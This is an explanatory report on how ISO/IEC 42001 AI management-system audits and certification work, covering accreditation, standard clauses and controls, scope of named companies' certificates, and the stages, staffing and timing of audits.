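# Management-system audits of AI compared with financial, information-security and product-safety audits

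## What an AI management-system audit is and who takes part

In an AI management-system audit, an auditor examines how an organisation governs its work with artificial intelligence. The management system consists of the policies, roles, processes and records the organisation uses to set and pursue its objectives. The auditor compares it with a published standard, mainly ISO/IEC 42001, and checks whether people follow the system in practice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that passes gets a certificate from the certification body, the outside organisation that ran the audit. Customers and regulators often see only the certificate.

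A buyer choosing a software supplier may find such a certificate among the bid documents. Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, has put its certificate online. The scope of certification, meaning the activities, sites, products and services the certificate covers, is the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, in consulting services, and in internal processes. The certificate refers to version 02 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026, which lists the controls the company applies or leaves out, with reasons. A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a required sign-off before a model is released. The last day on site was 2 April 2026, the certification decision came a week later, and the first surveillance audit (a smaller audit held between full ones) is due by 9 April 2027. The certificate includes a warning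 that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

The buyer learns from this that outsiders examined how Auditdata manages its use of AI in those activities and found it in line with the standard. This doesn't show whether any AI feature in the software is accurate or safe. Most of the scope wording concerns AI that the company's own staff use at work, so the buyer would have to ask the supplier whether the scope includes such features.

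According to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certification bodies (*Conformity assessment*, 2015), certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve its stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. This is a claim about capability, and the client sets the objectives. An organisation with modest objectives for its AI can satisfy it by pursuing them in an orderly way.

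### Audit, certification, accreditation

Assurance is the confidence a person can place in a claim because somebody else has checked it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard (ISO/IEC 17000), defines more exact terms. An audit is the process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements fixed beforehand. In attestation, which comes afterwards, somebody reviews the audit results, decides that they demonstrate fulfilment, and issues a statement saying so. Certification is attestation by an independent third party. Accreditation is third-party attestation by an accreditation body that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

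People often confuse certification with accreditation. A software company cannot be "accredited to ISO 42001", but it can hold a certificate from a certification body, which may or may not be accredited. ISO itself does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification.

Accountants also use the word attestation. An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion on a stated claim, and the one an AI buyer is most likely to see is a SOC 2 report on a supplier's security controls. A certificate is much shorter, usually a page or two with no description of what the auditor did. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the assurance it conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

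Checks also differ by whose interest the checker serves. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. An internal audit remains first-party even when an outside consultant carries it out, because the consultant acts for the organisation and under its control. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the result. For example, a bank might send its own staff, or hire a firm, to examine the company that supplies its credit-scoring model. In a third-party check, such as certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

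*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, from ANSI, the American standards institute, ranks third-party certification as the most credible of the three because of that independence. This seems right about motive. But a bank's own auditors can choose questions to suit the bank, while a certification body works to a standard and to a scope that the client proposed. ISO/IEC 17000 also defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority and does not mention money, so a certification body funded by its clients' fees still counts as a third party.

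### The chain, and who pays whom

| Participant | What it does | Who pays it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter (ISO and IEC) | Writes the standards, certifies nobody | Member bodies and buyers of standards | National members, who vote on the texts |
| Accreditation body | Assesses and authorises certification bodies | Largely the certification bodies | Other accreditation bodies |
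| Certification body | Audits the client; grants, refuses or withdraws the certificate | The client | An accreditation body, if it has sought accreditation |
| Client | Runs the AI management system | Its customers | The certification body |
| Relying party (buyer, insurer, regulator) | Decides how much weight to give the certificate | Nobody in the chain | Nobody in the chain |

The British certifier BSI, already accredited by the British body UKAS and the Dutch body RvA, gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, the North American accreditation body, in March 2026 (BSI 2026). Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through an international arrangement, so a certificate issued under a Dutch accreditation can be accepted in Canada. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has run that arrangement in place of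 the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories. According to the Spanish accreditation body ENAC, Global ACI's first members included 156 accreditation bodies. Certificates with the old IAF mark are still valid, and ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives 1 January 2029 as the earliest date the mark is expected to end.

The organizations being assessed in this chain pay their assessors, whose judgments are supposed to give others confidence in them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality, along with the threats that arise when auditors review their own earlier work, grow too familiar with a client, or fear that the client will replace them. The remedy is mostly procedural. The certification body must document each threat and how it reduces it, and its top management must review any remaining risk. The standard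 rules out a few relationships altogether, such as a certification body certifying its own wholly owned subsidiary.

An accreditation body provides the outside check on certification bodies. It typically audits each one once a year and can withdraw its accreditation, according to *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* by DNV, itself a certifier. The certification body usually pays the accreditation body, just as the audited organization usually pays the certification body. The relying party pays neither, so it has no say in the scope or depth of the audit.

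Accreditation is also optional. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the decision to the certification body, and ISO's general guidance adds that a body without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. But a buyer cannot easily tell whether an unaccredited body is reputable. IAF (2024) warned that unaccredited certificates look like accredited ones. IAF had an interest in saying so, but the point is hard to dispute because the phrase "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is the same for both.

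A buyer should look for an accreditation mark on the certificate and then confirm it with the accreditation body or in CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates only (ISO, *How to verify an accredited certification*). The accreditation has to cover AI management systems specifically, and a certification body with a long record in quality or environmental certification may not have that accreditation. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, only four certification bodies held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the joint Australian and New Zealand accreditation body.

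### The standards behind the certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements the client must meet. SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, drafted it, and BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) dates its publication to 18 December 2023. IEC (2023) describes it as the first management-system standard for AI, meant for organisations that provide or use AI-based products or services. Europe has since adopted it as a European standard, and SIST published the Slovenian edition, *Information technology* (2026), in May 2026.

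ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the requirements for certification bodies, whatever kind of management system they audit. Before the first version appeared in 2006, accreditation bodies used separate guides for quality and environmental management, and expectations of auditors varied by sector and region. The 2015 edition is still current. The Japanese Standards Association's July 2026 briefing, *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会*, lists new editions of the rules for inspection bodies and for bodies that certify individual people, but none for ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO 19011, the separate guidance on how to conduct management-system audits, got a new edition in May 2026.

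In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with rules for certifying AI management systems. Its strictest provisions concern conflicts of interest (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025). A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not perform their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the two items that stand out on Auditdata's certificate, the version of the statement of applicability and the sentence about labelling.

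The competence rules for auditors are less demanding than one might expect. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. Between them, the team members must know the client's technical field, such as image recognition or fraud detection. Team leaders are normally expected to complete three AI management-system audits as part of their training, but until the end of 2027 experience from three information-security audits can count instead. People with this background should be well able to check whether a company follows its own release procedure, but it is much less certain that they could tell a good test of a model from a poor one.

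Some certificates also predate these rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced accredited certification for four named AI services in November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. A buyer looking at an early certificate can reasonably ask whether the certification body has since moved to the new requirements.

### How many organisations hold a certificate

No reliable count exists, and the figure in circulation, about 350 organisations worldwide by mid-2026, is at best a rough indication of scale. NovelVista, a training company, takes it from unnamed industry compilations and notes that ISO keeps no official consolidated total.

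CertSearch cannot settle the matter. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) reports that the database held more than 2.5 million certifications in January 2025, but that total covers all management-system standards together. It excludes unaccredited certificates and may also omit some accredited ones. In an undated notice, *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, the German accreditation body DAkkS takes the view that a certification body needs the client's written consent to pass certificate data to the database. A missing entry therefore does not prove that a claim is false, but it is a reason to contact the certification body.

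Even if the true number is several times 350, certified organisations are a very small and self-selected group. A fifth of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001* from EVS, the Estonian standards body. Many more organisations borrow from the standard than seek a certificate. BSI cites a figure of 26% for those taking steps to align with it. Organisations can describe themselves as "aligned" without an outside check.

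### Six questions for comparing audits

"Audit" also refers to examining a company's accounts or its security controls, and product-safety assessors do related work on goods before sale. A buyer may receive documents from several of these regimes for the same AI supplier, and can compare them by asking six questions about each.

1. What does the auditor examine? It may be a management system, a set of accounts, a group of security controls or a product. An AI supplier can do well on one and badly on another.
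2. Against what criteria? It matters who wrote them, and how much the client may choose. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the client proposes the scope and justifies which controls it leaves out.
3. On what evidence? Auditors can read documents, interview staff, watch work being done, draw samples of records or run tests, and these differ a great deal in how easily a client can stage them.
4. With what stated confidence? An auditor of financial statements aims at reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has no such scale, only a note that audits rely on sampling and so cannot guarantee complete conformity.
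5. Who pays the auditor, and who supervises the auditor? The client pays in most regimes, which leaves supervision to make the difference. It ranges from a voluntary arrangement with an accreditation body to a public regulator with legal powers.
6. What follows from failure? A certification body can refuse, suspend or withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and unless a contract or a law requires one, the company may go on selling the same AI system the next day. Where the law makes a product assessment a condition of sale, a failure keeps the product off the market.

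## Setting the criteria and the scope

In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, many of the criteria come from the organisation being audited. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, sets out the rule from ISO/IEC 17021-1 that the criteria are the requirements of the standard together with the processes and documents the client has developed for its management system. If a company's procedure requires quarterly tests of its models and the company tests them once a year, the auditor records a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. If the procedure requires only yearly tests, the auditor can object only by showing that yearly testing does not meet a requirement of the standard.

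### What clauses 4 to 10 require

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces them word for word. Other ISO management-system standards use the same clause numbers, so a company already certified for information security will recognise the layout.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to consider what its AI systems are for and determine its own role, for instance as the developer of a model or as a customer using someone else's. It must also identify the outside parties that have relevant requirements, decide which of those requirements it will address, and set the boundaries of the management system. Clause 5 requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources, and give someone the authority to keep the management system in line with the standard and report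 on its performance.

Most of the work specific to AI falls under clause 6. The organisation sets risk criteria for distinguishing acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. In the AI risk assessment, it estimates the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood of each risk, and compares the resulting risk level with those criteria. It then selects controls for the risks that need treatment. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The organisation also sets AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable".

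Clause 6 requires an AI system impact assessment separate from the risk assessment. The risk assessment covers risks that help or hinder the organisation's own AI objectives, so a company whose only objective is faster hiring could overlook unfair rankings. In the impact assessment, the company must consider what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society, whatever its objectives are. It must then take the results into account in the risk assessment, so that harms to outsiders can be included even when they cost the company nothing.

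Clause 7 covers competence, awareness, communication and document control. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out its plans. It repeats both assessments at intervals it has chosen and when significant changes occur, applies its controls, monitors whether they work, and keeps control over what suppliers provide.

Clause 9 requires internal audits, which check the system against the standard and the organisation's own rules. The audit results go to a management review, along with monitoring results and trends in nonconformities, and top management must decide what to improve or change. The required inputs to that review do not include the results of risk and impact assessments, so it is worth checking whether these reach top management by another route. Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct nonconformities, look for their causes and for similar cases elsewhere, and review whether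 the correction worked.

### The Annex A controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | Example of what the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Policies (A.2) | 3 | Documents an AI policy and reviews it |
| Internal organisation (A.3) | 2 | Sets up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources (A.4) | 5 | Documents the data, tools, computing and staff behind a system |
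| Impact assessment (A.5) | 4 | Documents the results and keeps them for a defined period |
| AI system life cycle (A.6) | 9 | Defines tests, and keeps event logs at least while the system is in use |
| Data (A.7) | 5 | Sets data-quality requirements and ensures that the data meet them |
| Information for interested parties (A.8) | 4 | Gives outsiders a way to report adverse impacts |
| Use of AI systems (A.9) | 3 | Ensures that people use a system as intended |
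| Third parties and customers (A.10) | 3 | Allocates responsibilities among suppliers, partners and customers |

An organisation seeking ISO 42001 certification need not use all 38 controls in Annex A, and it may design its own. It first identifies its risks and chooses controls to address them, then compares its selection with Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any necessary controls. Sigman (2025), an auditor at the certifier Schellman, simplifies this in *ISO 42001* by including compliance with the 38 controls among the certification requirements.

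The organisation's statement of applicability lists the controls it has selected. The organisation can justify excluding a control on the grounds that its risk assessment shows no need for it and that no law or other external requirement calls for it.

The controls are short, and most require the organisation to define, document or establish something. None contains the words "fairness" or "bias". Those words appear in Annex B, the implementation guidance, where nearly every sentence uses "should" or "can" rather than "shall". An organisation may modify or replace that guidance and need not explain in its statement of applicability which parts it ignored. Two companies' statements can therefore look the same for every control even if only one of the companies tests for bias.

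### One risk, from the register to the record

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the model ranks applicants over fifty lower than equally qualified younger ones. The company has recorded that it provides the system, that employers are its customers, and that applicants are the people the system affects. In the impact assessment, it notes that a low rank can prevent someone from getting a job, since the guidance in Annex B suggests considering effects on people's "life opportunities". It also notes that an employer could foreseeably misuse the system by rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading the applications.

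The finding goes into the list of assessed risks, usually called the risk register. ISO/IEC 42001 does not use that term, but it requires the organisation to keep the results of every assessment. A useful entry would give the consequences (lost jobs for applicants, legal claims against employers and the company), the likelihood (high, because the model learned from past hiring decisions), the resulting level of risk, and the person responsible.

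To treat the risk, the company picks several controls from Annex A. Under A.7.4 it sets requirements for the data, including how well older applicants are represented. Under A.6.2.4 it defines a test in which the data team runs the model on a fixed set of applications before each release and compares how often it shortlists each age group. Under A.6.2.5 it allows a release only if the rate for older applicants is at least 90% of the rate for younger ones. Under A.6.2.6 it repeats the comparison every month on live data, because a model's performance can change when the applicants change, even if nobody alters the model.

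Each release should then leave a record with the versions of the model and test data, the date, the number of applicants in each group, both rates, the threshold, and the name of the person who approved the release. If the model shortlists 20% of younger applicants and 17% of older ones, the ratio is 0.85, so the model fails. The file should show that the company held the release back, and it should include the cause the company found, the changes it made, and the result of the retest. An internal auditor can take a few releases and check that each has a record dated before the release. If somebody released the model despite the failed test, clause 10 applies, and the case should appear in the trends that top management reviews.

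Under the guidance, a company whose system cannot meet the documented criteria should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", but release is not forbidden. Management could lower the threshold to 80% or formally accept the remaining risk. Either can conform to the standard if the right people approve it and the company documents it, so an auditor should look at the threshold's history as well as its current value.

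### Why two certified companies can accept different risks

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have risk criteria, to assess risks so that the results are consistent, valid and comparable, and to have management approve the remaining risk. It sets no numerical limit on how a model may behave. The organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, which measure to use, and how often to assess, audit and review.

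A competitor could sell the same hiring model with a threshold of 80% and release it at a ratio of 0.85. Both companies could hold valid certificates, because each follows its own criteria. NIST, the US standards institute, reads the standard in the same way. Its crosswalk between its AI risk framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs the clauses on risk with practices that depend on "the organization's risk tolerance".

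The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold. Annex B gives the F1 score as an example. It combines precision, the share of the model's picks that are correct, with recall, the share of the suitable applicants that the model picks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The organisation decides whether the F1 score suits its purpose and what minimum value to require. A hiring model could have a high F1 score across all applicants and still rank older applicants lower, particularly if few of them apply. A company that measured only the overall score would meet its own criterion without detecting this risk.

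It makes sense to leave these decisions to the organisation because the same standard applies to a spam filter and to a system that helps diagnose cancer, and no single error rate would suit both. Annex B also suggests comparing a system with the non-AI process it replaces, and only the organisation is likely to have the figures for that comparison. But a buyer cannot tell from two suppliers' certificates which supplier is stricter.

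Some limits apply. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to establish that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for and achieved the objectives it set for its management system. An auditor could reasonably object to criteria so loose that every risk passes. But a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 as reproduced by NABCB, so an auditor might not notice that an 80% threshold breaks local discrimination law.

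The standard requires the organisation to make its AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but not its risk criteria. A buyer who cares about the risk threshold will have to ask for it, and preferably write it into the contract.

### How the scope is chosen and checked

Under Clause 4.3, a client proposing a scope must consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, but it need not include every AI system it has. The scope also affects who counts as management. The standard defines "organization" as only the part of a larger entity that is within the scope, and "top management" as the people who direct that part. If a large company certifies one product, the head of the product division may be the one who signs the policy and carries out the management review.

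ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects this. The auditors also check that the risk assessment extends to the boundaries of the scope and covers its connections to outside services. The hiring company could not certify its ranking model while leaving out how it collects the training data. If it rents servers or buys a language model from a supplier, it must address the risks of that dependence, even though the supplier's own work is outside the scope. The audit report must state whether the scope is appropriate.

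This rule prevents a company from excluding an awkward process from a system it has chosen to certify, but it seems to do much less to stop the company from leaving out a whole system. For example, the hiring company could certify the chatbot that answers its customers' questions, and the wording doesn't clearly require it to include the ranking model.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, what its scope is, and in which city and country the client is located, although a client can ask it to limit this disclosure in exceptional cases. The required disclosures do not include the statement of applicability, so a buyer has to get it from the supplier.

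### What the certificates of four companies cover

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells office-automation software, has put its full certificate online. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) describes the certificate's scope in unusual detail. Larger companies' public pages tend to give less. AWS lists four services. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* names two products, and Microsoft (2025) identifies Mastermind as the certifier for both. The announcement by Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, names no products.

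| Holder | Certifier and date | Products | Sites | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation Anywhere | A-LIGN, 21 October 2025 | All AI-based automation products delivered to customers, on cloud servers the company manages | San Jose headquarters | Covers development of its own models; lists the role of AI user but does not describe staff use |
| AWS | Schellman, announced November 2024 | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | None named in the announcement | Not mentioned |
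| Microsoft | Mastermind, March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | None named on the overview page | Development mentioned in general terms; internal use not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Schellman, announced 13 January 2025 | None named in the announcement | None named | Development mentioned in general terms; internal use not mentioned |

The Automation Anywhere certificate comes closest to answering a buyer's questions. It covers the company's own models and the features it builds on models from suppliers such as Microsoft and Google. Legal, procurement and customer support staff are in scope only as "restricted inclusions", a term the certificate does not explain. The scope refers to servers managed by the company, so its wording does not cover customers that run the software on their own servers.

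The suppliers' certificates do not fill every gap. Automation Anywhere lists two AWS services that it uses to run models, Bedrock and SageMaker, but only Bedrock was among the four services AWS announced as certified in 2024. Because the scope can grow, a buyer should check AWS's current list of certified services. According to AWS, its certificate covers its AI management process for the named services and does not make customers certified. Microsoft lets customers use the Copilot certificate in their own assessments but tells them to have an assessor examine their own controls and how they have set up the product. An employer that uses Copilot to summarise job applications is still responsible for that use.

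Anthropic's announcement describes a framework for managing the risks of "our AI systems" and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic help page lists the certification under commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends users of the consumer plans to another page. This suggests, but does not establish, that the certificate covers only commercial products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes the certificate without any scope wording. A buyer who needs to know whether the scope includes training new models, or the use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff, should read the certificate and ask the company if the wording is unclear.

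AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports zero nonconformities for Copilot in its second yearly audit. Like the certificate itself, a clean audit result applies only to products within the certified scope.

### Warning signs

The most common problem is probably a narrow scope that a supplier advertises as if it covered the whole company. A supplier that says "We are ISO 42001 certified" may have a certificate that covers only one of its fifty products. Large companies often certify product by product. Microsoft announced certification for its Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot separately from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists the three certified products in its title. A buyer should check that the scope wording includes the exact product in the contract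 and the way it will be hosted. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids clients to imply that a certificate applies to activities or sites outside its scope, or that it certifies a product. It makes sense to report misleading claims, because the certification body has to act on them and can withdraw the certificate.

A buyer who has the statement of applicability can easily spot exclusions without reasons. "Not applicable" repeats the decision without explaining it. Some reasons are also inadequate when checked against the control. For example, a company that buys its model from a supplier might exclude A.7.4, on data quality, because it does not train models. But the control covers data used to "develop and operate" a system, which for hiring software includes every application the model reads. The supplier's earlier testing is also an inadequate reason to exclude the control on testing, because the supplier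 will not have tested the model on this company's applicants.

The date of the statement of applicability is also worth checking. Auditdata's was three weeks old on the last day of its audit. Automation Anywhere's certificate refers to version 1.2, dated 4 June 2025, and runs until October 2028. An old version may still be accurate if little has changed. But a company that has since switched models or started selling AI agents should have reassessed its risks, and an unchanged statement would suggest that it has not. If there is a newer version, the buyer should ask what changed and whether the certification body has examined it, because the certificate covers only the version printed on it.

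## Carrying out the audit, from application to renewal

A certification audit begins with an application. If the organization passes, it receives a three-year certificate and has a smaller audit each year. NABCB's checklist reproduces the ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 rules for each step.

### Application and impartiality

The applicant tells the certification body what scope it wants, where its sites are, what staff and technology it has, and which relevant work it outsources. It must also disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system and, if so, who. The certification body then checks that it is competent to do the audit and that nothing threatens its impartiality. If it declines the application, it must give the applicant its reasons.

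The question about consultants supports the ban on certification bodies advising their own clients. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body's staff may lecture on a public course if they give only generic information, but they may not train one client in-house. An auditor may point out that the client could improve its data checks, but may not recommend a particular method or tool. The certification body also may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper for clients of a particular consultancy.

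ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises a two-year wait as a way to deal with earlier involvement with a company. A certification body that has carried out a company's internal audits should wait two years after the last one before certifying the company's management system. The same wait applies if a consultancy related to the certification body advised the company. An individual who consulted for the company should also stay off its audit for two years. Certification bodies may still use freelance auditors, since a contract with an individual does not count as outsourcing.

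Readiness assessments come close to giving advice. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes an optional review before the formal audit that identifies gaps so the client can close them. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body may do preliminary work only to determine the scope and whether the client is ready. This work may not lead to advice or justify a shorter audit. A client that wants help closing the gaps should hire a different firm.

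Before the audit, the certification body must also ask the company whether any information is too sensitive for the auditors to see, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the certification body cannot audit the management system properly without that information, the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access. AI companies guard their models and training data closely, so they should agree on access before booking audit dates.

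### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have university-level education or training, four years in IT or data protection, a year of AI-related work and 24 hours of training, and to keep up with developments in AI and auditing. Within the last five years, each auditor must also have completed at least ten audit days, or three complete management-system audits, under a more experienced auditor.

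The audit experience can come from other kinds of management system, including quality management. The rule on AI experience does not specify the type of work, so a year spent writing AI policies could presumably count as much as a year spent training models. Even so, the AI rules set numerical requirements for experience, while the 2024 edition of the equivalent information-security rules dropped its numerical requirements for work experience and training, according to IAF.

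The chartered accountants' body ICAEW points out in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that one person is unlikely to have all the skills this kind of audit needs. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore lets team members divide some of these skills among themselves. Between them, the auditors must know all the Annex A controls, impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development and machine-learning methods. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. If older applicants complained about hiring software, for instance, the team should be able to decide whether to examine the data requirements, the release test or the monthly monitoring. A technical expert can join the team to advise, but only under an auditor's direction.

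A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, team leaders may count three information-security audits (under ISO/IEC 27001) instead, because hardly anyone could have met that requirement when the standard was new.

The temporary rule seems reasonable, because the two standards share most of their structure and a good lead auditor can run either kind of audit. But it means the person leading an audit in 2026 or 2027 may never have audited an AI management system. The certification body must give the client the auditors' names and, on request, their backgrounds, early enough for the client to object. It makes sense for a client with complicated models to ask how many AI audits the lead auditor has done.

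### How much time the auditors get

The certification body cannot set the length of the audit freely. The annex on audit time is normative, meaning binding, in ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). Sensiba, an American accounting firm, reproduces its starting figures in *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. They depend on how many people work on AI and on the client's role. An "AI producer" is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying products or services that use AI. Some of the figures, in auditor days, are:

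| People involved in AI | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, so a team of two uses two auditor days each day. The figures for producers appear to follow those for information security. An example from European Accreditation (2024), the association of European accreditation bodies, gives 10 auditor days for 50 people and 13 for 150.

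The headcount covers people whose work affects the AI management system, including contractors and relevant support staff. Part-time work counts as a fraction of a full-time job. Leaving out support teams is a common mistake, according to Sensiba, and makes the calculated audit too short.

Headcount is a rough guide to risk. Ten people can run a model that affects millions, and under the table auditors would have about five days to examine how they manage it. Certification bodies correct for this to some extent. The Irish standards body NSAI starts from the number of people and applies percentage adjustments for regulated sectors, complex AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses, and reliance on third parties.

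It isn't entirely clear whether technical experts' time counts toward the audit time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes it, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit times as covering the team and "potential technical experts on site". The client should ask whether an expert's time would be added to the quoted auditor days or taken out of them.

### Stage 1: design and readiness

In stage 1, the auditor examines how the client has designed its management system and whether the client is ready for stage 2, the main audit. The British certifier LRQA usually spends two days on this, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. Its auditor reviews the scope, the AI policy and objectives, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability, and the records of internal audits and management reviews. The auditor also interviews top management and plans stage 2.

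Stage 1 ends with a written report, which can include areas of concern, meaning problems that could become nonconformities if the client doesn't fix them. If the hiring-software company had a risk assessment but no impact assessment, the auditor would raise the omission here, giving the company a chance to carry one out. The certification body reviews the report before going ahead with stage 2, which it can postpone or cancel.

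ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no fixed interval between the stages, but the client should have enough time to deal with the concerns. Tamura gives 4 to 12 weeks as typical and six months as the maximum, after which the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

### Stage 2: whether the system works in practice

Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors use stage 2 to evaluate whether the client has put its management system into effect and to confirm that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work, and read documents and records, taking samples because they cannot check everything.

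At the hiring-software company, an auditor might ask a data scientist to explain the age comparison, then check the records of several releases and what the company did after any failed test.

LRQA also lists "functional testing" of controls, which it applies to a representative sample. For example, an auditor might ask an engineer to show that the release software blocks a model that has failed a test. The auditor would learn whether the block works, but not whether the model treats older applicants fairly.

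The company needs to have run its management system for a while before stage 2. LRQA expects at least one internal audit and one management review covering the scope, so a company that wrote its policies only a month earlier is unlikely to be ready. The auditors can do some of the work remotely if the certification body has analysed the risks, and both the audit plan and the report must include any remote work.

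### A timetable for a mid-sized company

Suppose the hiring-software company has 400 employees, with the equivalent of 100 full-time staff working on AI. It designs, builds and sells its own models, so it is a producer and starts at 12 auditor days. If the certification body decided that the company had several roles because its recruiters also use a bought-in chatbot within the scope, the figure would be 16. The example below uses 12 days with no adjustments, and its dates and division of time are illustrative.

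| Date | Step | Auditor days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Application, contract, choice of team | Not counted |
| February 2027 | Planning and preparation | 1 |
| 1–2 March 2027 | Stage 1, with one auditor | 2 |
| 26–29 April 2027 | Stage 2, with two auditors | 8 |
| May 2027 | Writing the report | 1 |
| 1 June 2027 | Certification decision | Not counted |
| By 1 June 2028 | First surveillance audit | 4 |
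| By 1 June 2029 | Second surveillance audit | 4 |
| Spring 2030 | Renewal audit | Calculated again |

The four days for each surveillance audit follow Tamura, who puts it at a third of the time for the initial audit. With eight-hour days, stage 2 gives the two auditors 64 hours between them, which they might spend like this:

| Process | Auditor hours |
|---|---|
| Opening, daily and closing meetings, and discussion within the team | 8 |
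| Leadership, AI policy, objectives and management review | 6 |
| Internal audit and corrective action | 6 |
| Risk assessment, impact assessment and statement of applicability | 10 |
| Data: sources, quality and preparation | 8 |
| Model development, testing and release | 10 |
| Monitoring, incidents and complaints | 6 |
| Suppliers, customers and information for users | 5 |
| Staff competence, resources and document control | 5 |

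Ten of the audit's 96 hours is probably a generous estimate for development, testing and release, because the other processes need attention too. If the company has four models in scope, each gets two and a half hours. In that time, an auditor could read the test procedure, interview the person who runs it, and go through several release records. That would leave little time to question whether the test is any good, and almost none to repeat it. If the surveillance audit divides its time in the same way, the four models share a little over three hours.

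A company that already holds an information-security certificate can combine its information-security and AI audits. The auditors must still cover every requirement of the AI standard, and combining the audits must not lower the quality of the audit.

### Findings and corrective action

When auditors find a nonconformity, they record the specific requirement the client failed to meet and the evidence for it. They discuss it with the client to make sure the evidence is accurate. They may not suggest what caused the nonconformity or how to fix it, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next audit. They also may not record a nonconformity as a milder "opportunity for improvement". If the auditors and the client cannot settle a disagreement, the team leader records it and refers it to the certification body.

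LRQA grades a nonconformity as major if the client lacks part of the management system or has failed to implement it, or if evidence raises significant doubt that the client can achieve its policy, follow regulations or meet customers' requirements. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not significantly affected what the system can do but needs attention before it gets worse.

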